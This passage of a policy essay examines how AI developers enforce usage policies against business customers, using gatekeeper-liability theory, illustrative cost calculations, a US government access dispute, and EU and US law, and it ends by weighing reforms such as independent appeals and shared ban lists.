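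Politics may also have played a part. Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude less than four months earlier, and Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to voluntarily take Fable off the market. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or reflected extreme caution about national security.

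### How access came back

In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and access to Fable 5 resumed worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Most customers had gone without Fable 5 for about 18 days.

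Anthropic promised closer cooperation at the same time, perhaps in return. It would give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release and assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is and a shared plan for responding to one. Such a scale could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a bypass was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work with the company as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much broader aim than repairing a safeguard.

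### Who has the last word on access?

The US government showed in June that it can end access to a model within hours, whatever the developer and its customers have agreed. It has been less successful at making a developer sell. Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act but chose the designation instead, and Anthropic kept both of its limits and lost the customer. In court, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A small developer that depended on government work might not be able to refuse.

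Courts can correct the government, but slowly. The June restrictions ended before any known ruling on whether they were lawful. The Pentagon litigation has lasted nine months, and in that time the department has replaced Claude almost everywhere in its classified work. Even if Anthropic won completely, the ruling wouldn't bring that work back, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

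Anthropic's complaints about the government closely resemble Belo's complaints about Anthropic. Each lost access or business immediately and heard the full case against it only later, if at all. The Washington court accepted that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections. AI developers give the same reason for suspending customers first. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, but the official who had made the decision refused in June. The main difference is that Anthropic was important enough for the Commerce Department to spend two weeks working out a solution with it. The tenant-screening startup would have had no comparable influence over Anthropic or the department.

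Customers outside the United States have even less say. A European or Indian company that builds on Claude can lose access because of a decision in San Francisco or Washington in which its own government has no part. A company running open-weight models on its own computers would keep working through an order like the one in June. As Constantin notes, the EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on.

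## What incentives does this system create, and what would change them?

A developer that closes an account may protect the public, but it also gives up the customer's payments. Legal scholars studied suppliers in this position long before generative AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for wrongs they did not commit but might have prevented. He wrote about gatekeepers, who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An AI developer can do this by refusing to serve a fraudster, much as an accountant can refuse to approve a company's false accounts.

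### When should a supplier police its customers?

Kraakman proposed four conditions for holding a gatekeeper liable, and Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) later applied them to internet companies. The table applies them to two customers of an AI developer.

| Condition | Anonymous customer writing malware | Startup that skips human review of tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalties can't deter the wrongdoer | Met if the police can't find the customer | Mostly not met, because an applicant or a housing authority can sue the startup |
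| The supplier has too little reason of its own to act | Partly met, since a well-known attack would embarrass the developer | Met, since a rejected applicant rarely makes the news |
| The supplier can stop the misconduct even if the wrongdoer looks elsewhere | Partly met, because open-weight models are weaker but available | Not met, because many models can rank applicants |
| The supplier can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost | Largely met, because the prompts show it | Not met, because the review happens outside the developer's servers |

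Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties, who here include honest customers whom a developer bans by mistake. Judged by these conditions, the case for making developers liable is fairly strong for malware but weak for tenant screening, where the authorities can deal with the startup directly.

In Zittrain's account of Kraakman, a gatekeeper can be a bouncer, who turns away people who fail a simple test; a chaperone, who knows clients well enough to monitor and influence them; or a whistleblower, who alerts the authorities. AI developers mostly act as bouncers towards small customers, whom they know only through classifiers and billing details. They can act as chaperones towards a bank whose lawyers they deal with every month, and they act as whistleblowers when they report images of child abuse.

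A gatekeeper is less independent when it needs the companies it checks more than they need it. Accountants depend on fees from the companies they check, and those companies can hire someone else. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes a newer arrangement in which American regulators require very large companies to police their business partners. Facebook, for example, must monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers. The smaller business usually relies on the large company as a client or an essential partner, so a threat to cut it off can be devastating. An AI developer depends on its largest customers for revenue, as accountants do, but a startup that has built its product on one model depends on that model's developer, as app developers depend on Facebook.

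### What a flagged customer is worth

A simple calculation shows how this affects enforcement. Suppose a classifier flags a customer, and there is about a 17% chance (0.165) that the customer really broke the rules. Suppose also that 5% of violations become scandals, and that a scandal costs the developer $2 million in legal fees, staff time and lost sales. These amounts are invented. The average cost of keeping the customer is then:

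0.165 × 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $16,500

The developer can ban the customer, keep it, or pay $1,000 for a careful investigation and ban it only if it is guilty. The table gives the developer's average gain over a year compared with an immediate ban, assuming the investigation always reaches the right answer.

| Customer's yearly value to the developer | Ban at once | Investigate, then ban if guilty | Keep |
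|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | −$583 | −$16,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $15,700 | $3,500 |
| $50 million | $0 | About $41.7 million | About $49.98 million |

The developer bans the $500 customer without investigating, because an investigation costs twice what the customer is worth. It investigates the $20,000 customer. It would keep the $50 million customer even after proving a violation, since a known violator costs it only $100,000 on average (5% of $2 million). It also has good reason to phone that customer and negotiate a change, which can reduce the cost further. In this example, the developer bans customers worth less than about $1,200 a year without investigating, and doesn't consider banning those worth more than about $94,000. It treats customers with identical flags in opposite ways, although nobody at the company decided to favour large ones.

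Bad publicity can give developers a reason to investigate small customers before banning them, but only if it follows mistaken bans. If one wrongful ban in 100 led to press coverage that cost the developer $100,000, banning the $500 customer at once would cost $835 on average, more than the $583 investigation. Belo's complaint on X had this kind of effect. A fine for bans that a developer can't justify would have the same effect, and would also protect companies with no social media following.

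Publicity about violations mainly affects customers that bring in moderate revenue. If courts made developers compensate victims, raising the cost of a scandal from $2 million to $20 million, the developer would investigate customers worth up to almost $1 million a year. The $500 customer would be no better off. The developer would keep the $50 million customer even if every violation led to a $2 million scandal. It would drop that customer only if the expected cost of keeping it exceeded $50 million, as it would with a 5% chance of losing more than $1 billion. A law that forbids serving such a customer, or a penalty based on what the developer earned from it, would work better than a fixed fine.

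With more accurate detection, far fewer innocent companies would lose access, but those that did would be less likely to get a proper review. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of innocent customers instead of 0.5%, about 500 innocent businesses in a million would be at risk instead of about 5,000. But two thirds of flagged customers would then be guilty, so an investigation would be worth paying for only if the customer brought in about $3,000 a year or more. Cheaper reviews would help innocent companies more directly. If an investigation cost $400 instead of $1,000, it would be worth paying for even for the $500 customer at the 0.5% error rate.

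The developer also bears little of the harm from its enforcement mistakes. A fraud victim's losses affect it only if they lead to a scandal or a lawsuit, and a wrongly banned startup's lost revenue affects it only through the fees the startup stops paying. Developers therefore have too little reason to stop some harmful customers or to avoid banning harmless ones.

No developer publishes its bans by customer size, so outsiders can't test this reasoning against real decisions, and the known cases conflict. If IDC is right about SpaceX's computing power, Anthropic kept supplying Cursor because the new owner was a valuable partner. But Anthropic gave up its Pentagon work rather than drop two rules, so a developer's principles, or its employees' opinions, can matter more than one customer's money.

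### How deployers respond

A deployer that fears a ban and doesn't know what causes one has reason to stay well inside the rules. Suppose the tenant-screening startup wants to add a feature that spots forged pay slips. Its prompts would often mention forged documents, which both developers forbid customers to produce. The startup might drop the feature because a classifier could mistake those prompts for attempts at forgery, and landlords would lose a legitimate tool. Klyman warned in 2024 that scrupulous enforcement can limit beneficial uses. It is hard to measure how often this happens because companies don't announce the products they decide not to build.

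Deployers can also use several suppliers. If each of two developers had a 2% chance of wrongly suspending the startup in a given year, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 0.04%. But the startup would send the same kind of traffic to both, so their mistakes could be related. If the second developer's classifier repeated the first's mistake in half of cases, the chance of losing both would be 1%, only half the risk of relying on one supplier.

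A company that adds a second supplier also takes on a second set of rules. A startup that wants to be able to switch at short notice has to follow the stricter policy on every point. A company that chooses a model for each task has an incentive to pick the developer whose policy allows that task. It can write its campaign material with Claude and its gambling advertisements with a model whose developer permits them.

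When OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, IDC expected that Cursor would rely more on Anthropic and that its new owner would try harder to make Grok competitive. Both responses would have left Cursor dependent on fewer outside developers, so a cut-off can concentrate the market as well as push deployers to diversify. IDC also noted that a platform offering many models gains flexibility but remains exposed to changes in each supplier's prices and access.

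The Pentagon is the clearest example of a customer leaving over a usage rule, and some businesses avoided Fable 5 because of its data retention. There is less evidence that ordinary deployers choose open-weight models to escape the rules. Many popular models have permissive licences, but companies may choose them for their price, for privacy or because they can keep using them if a supplier disappears.

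If the most careless deployers do leave a developer, its enforcement will appear to have improved, because its count of violations will fall even though the same violations continue on another company's model. Kraakman's third condition concerns this problem, which limits what any single developer can achieve.

### Do developers compete to be stricter or looser?

Competition can push developers to loosen or tighten their rules, and their recent changes depend partly on who would bear the harm. In 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring approval for every product, which let it serve many more customers. Anthropic has dropped most of its restrictions on political campaigning since 2025. Both changes made the developers' services more attractive to honest businesses. OpenAI's Pentagon deal also shows how quickly a competitor can replace a stricter company.

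Over the same period, both developers tightened their control over cyberattacks, biology and access through resellers, areas where a single disaster could damage the developer as well as the public. OpenAI also widened its ban on using outputs to train competing models, which protects its sales. By contrast, a deployer that ignores the rules on human review harms applicants who can't easily trace the harm to a particular model.

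Two of Anthropic's decisions don't fit this pattern well. Its 2026 policy extended the high-risk requirements to companies that sell only to other businesses, which probably lost the company some goodwill and earned it little. Anthropic also imposed data retention that it expected to be unpopular. OpenAI declined to follow, and both companies went on to develop systems that leave the logs with the customer. In that case, competition produced a compromise that was better for customers and kept some of the safety benefit.

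A law can set a minimum standard that competition can't lower. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. EU lawmakers added the ban through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, and it takes effect in December 2026. After that, a developer would gain nothing in Europe by tolerating "nudification" apps to win customers.

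### How the law relies on usage policies

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' limits and meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires this information to include the applicable acceptable use policies, along with details such as the model's licence and intended tasks.

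Until the EU publishes a formal standard, developers may show that they comply with EU rules by following an approved code of practice. Those that don't follow the code must prove their compliance in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. This system gives developers a reason to keep good documentation, but no extra credit for catching violators.

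Developers that release a model and its details under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide this documentation, unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk under the Act. The developers with the least control over the startup may therefore also give it the least information.

The Act can also make it less burdensome for a developer to ban high-risk uses outright than to permit them carefully. Under *Article 25*, a company that turns an ordinary AI system, such as a general chat assistant, into a high-risk one becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help it by sharing technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

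A developer that bans recruitment uses avoids some of the work required of one that allows them with human review. If deployers ignore the ban, job applicants don't benefit from the help the Act intended deployers to receive, or from the conditions the developer would have set. Another paragraph of the same article reduces this advantage. It requires the supplier of a model that goes into a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and technical help it will give. Developers that ban the use are not exempt.

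The European Commission has tried to stop companies from relying on their terms of service alone to exclude high-risk uses. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an exclusion isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. If a provider's materials present a system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system itself may count as high-risk.

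That is sensible for a company that forbids recruitment uses in its terms but advertises them on its homepage. It is awkward for Anthropic, which openly allows high-risk recommendations under certain conditions. The Commission still has time to fix this problem, because the guidelines are a non-binding draft and the high-risk rules don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office is also preparing guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

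Lawyers encourage companies to rely on usage policies. *The Role of Acceptable Use Policies in AI*, from the Irish law firm William Fry, presents them as a critical way to comply with the AI Act, while acknowledging that they are hard to enforce.

American states rely on usage policies in a similar way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about known harmful or inappropriate uses, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. Texas's 2025 law goes further in protecting developers. Under it, a company isn't liable merely because someone else used its system in a way the law prohibits.

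These laws give developers a reason to write a rule down, whether or not they check that customers follow it. Because the policies mainly impose duties on customers, they also contain few promises that an injured third party could hold the developer to.

### Who pays when a deployer's product does harm?

Developers' contracts shift responsibility towards deployers through indemnities and clauses about end users. Part of this is reasonable, because the startup, not Anthropic, chooses its landlords and designs its review step. But a contract between two companies can't remove the rights of someone who never signed it.

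Courts have already heard claims against a supplier over another company's AI product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot service Character.AI. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology for the service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't establish when a model's developer has to pay.

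The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes such claims easier. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk et al., 2026) explains that software and AI systems now expressly count as products. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. A patient injured by a medical agent could therefore claim, but a tenant who lost a flat or a customer whose agent made a bad investment probably couldn't.

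The directive also covers makers of defective components, which could include the model's developer, and contracts can't limit the injured person's claim. The developer could still use its indemnity to recover the money from the deployer. But if an injured patient won €2 million and the deployer had only €50,000, the indemnity would be worth €50,000 at most. A developer facing such claims has reason to check whether its customers are insured. These checks protect the public but make it harder for small companies to get access to the model.

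The EU has no general liability law written for AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally did so that October. The proposal would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and to prove that an AI system caused their loss, which is hard for a rejected tenant to do. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026), including how to assign responsibility along the supply chain.

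Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament is divided over new rules, even among the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators has proposed making the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. The senators argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

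Liability can also discourage a company from looking for violations. Zittrain describes two early cases about defamatory messages on online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable because it believed the company couldn't check what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as responsible for its users' messages because it did screen them. Together, the cases gave services that wanted to avoid lawsuits a reason to stop screening. Congress overturned the Prodigy decision in 1996.

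The complaint about OpenAI and the alleged stalker could make AI developers less willing to monitor for misuse, because it relies on the fact that OpenAI's own system had flagged him. A developer that had checked nothing would have left no such record. Cunningham's *Beyond Liability* argues that threats of liability make financial gatekeepers less willing to look for fraud, and proposes rewarding those who do their job well. OpenAI already does something similar by taking narrower action against deployers that send safety identifiers. A legislature could also limit damages for developers that pass an audit of their monitoring.

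### Reforms, and what each would cost

If developers had to report their bans, warnings and reversals separately for businesses and consumers, and for small and large businesses, others could notice when they wrongly banned small companies. The reports would cost little, because developers already hold most of the records. But a developer that refused every appeal would have no reversals to report, and could appear to make no mistakes. Critics could also count the recent rise in Anthropic's overturn rate against the company, even if fairer review caused it. An outside reviewer would therefore need to check a random sample of refused appeals.

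**Reasons and time to fix a violation.** Giving a flagged customer a week to respond helps the innocent and lets the guilty continue for a week. Suppose a wrongful week offline costs a business $4,000. If 16.5% of flagged customers are guilty, waiting does more good than harm as long as a guilty customer's extra week causes less than about $20,000 of damage:

(0.835 × $4,000) ÷ 0.165 ≈ $20,000

A missing notice to rental applicants would usually fall below that amount, and an attack on a hospital would far exceed it. A sensible rule would therefore require a week's notice before suspension for violations that do harm slowly, and allow immediate suspension for malware, fraud and weapons. The notice period would also give deployers a reason to admit a mistake and fix it. Some will expect no penalty for a first violation, so the notice period should not apply to repeat offenders.

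**Independent appeals** could be modeled on the outside dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act, whose fees the online platform pays when a user wins. If AI developers had to pay $1,000 for each appeal they lost, investigating the $500 customer in the earlier example before banning it would be worthwhile only if about 70% of wrongly banned customers appealed. In the first half of 2026, about 3.5% of the accounts Anthropic banned led to an appeal. Many of the others presumably belonged to spammers, but a 70% appeal rate among wrongly banned customers still looks unrealistic.

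Independent appeals would do more for larger businesses like Belo, which have enough at stake to use them. They would also correct investigations that reached the wrong answer, if the outside body decided within days. Small customers would benefit more from a quick, cheap human review before a ban takes effect.

Legal protection would let researchers test AI products without risking their accounts or a lawsuit, so they would expose more violations. If this doubled the chance that a violation became a scandal, from 5% to 10%, the developer in the earlier example would investigate customers worth up to about $194,000 a year instead of $94,000. Researchers could also compare how developers treat different customers.

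A law could keep out attackers who pose as researchers by protecting only people who register a project, report dangerous findings privately before publishing them and don't extract instructions for weapons. Some attackers would still try to abuse the exemption, but the developer could keep blocking dangerous outputs without closing the researcher's account. Developers have little reason to offer broad protection voluntarily, because the research would expose their own failures as well as their customers'.

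*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on rules against money laundering. The proposal would require gatekeepers to tell a regulator when they suspected a client of wrongdoing, and give them some immunity in return. Because suspicion alone would trigger the duty, gatekeepers would find it harder to ignore signs of wrongdoing. The regulator could also combine reports from several companies, which would help against an attacker who splits requests among Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft.

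Tuch's main concern is the immunity. If it is broad, gatekeepers may send a report and stop checking, but if it is narrow, reporting adds a burden and may increase their liability by proving that they saw a warning sign. For AI, the duty would also send confidential prompts to the state, most of them from innocent customers if the reports relied on raw flags. The duty is easiest to justify for a short list of severe harms. The United States already requires providers to report child abuse material they find, but they have no general duty to search for it.

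Williams and colleagues consider a related rule for companies that fine-tune hosted models. Developers would have to watch for prohibited changes, then report them to the regulator, withdraw access, or both. The rule would build on checks that developers already run, but it might lead them to forbid harmless changes too.

**Shared ban lists.** A customer banned by one developer can often move to another. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers might have to refuse companies that have broken their obligations when modifying a model, and note that this would need some kind of central register. A register would make Kraakman's third condition easier to meet, because wrongdoers would have fewer alternatives. Developers already share some information about attackers, which helped Anthropic trace the fake accounts that copied Claude.

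But a shared list would also spread every mistake. If the developer in the earlier example shared everyone its classifier flagged, about five out of six companies on the list would be innocent. Listed companies would lose their backup supplier at the same time as their main one, so honest deployers would fear a ban much more. Agreements among competitors to refuse the same customers can also break competition law, especially if a developer could use the list against a rival.

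A defensible shared list of rule-breaking companies would include only those whose serious violations, such as malware or organised fraud, had been confirmed by a person. Each developer would still decide for itself whom to serve. Listed companies would be told and could appeal to an independent body, and entries would expire after a fixed period. Developers could get much of the benefit at less risk by sharing technical signs of an attack, such as stolen keys and the addresses of fake accounts, instead of company names.
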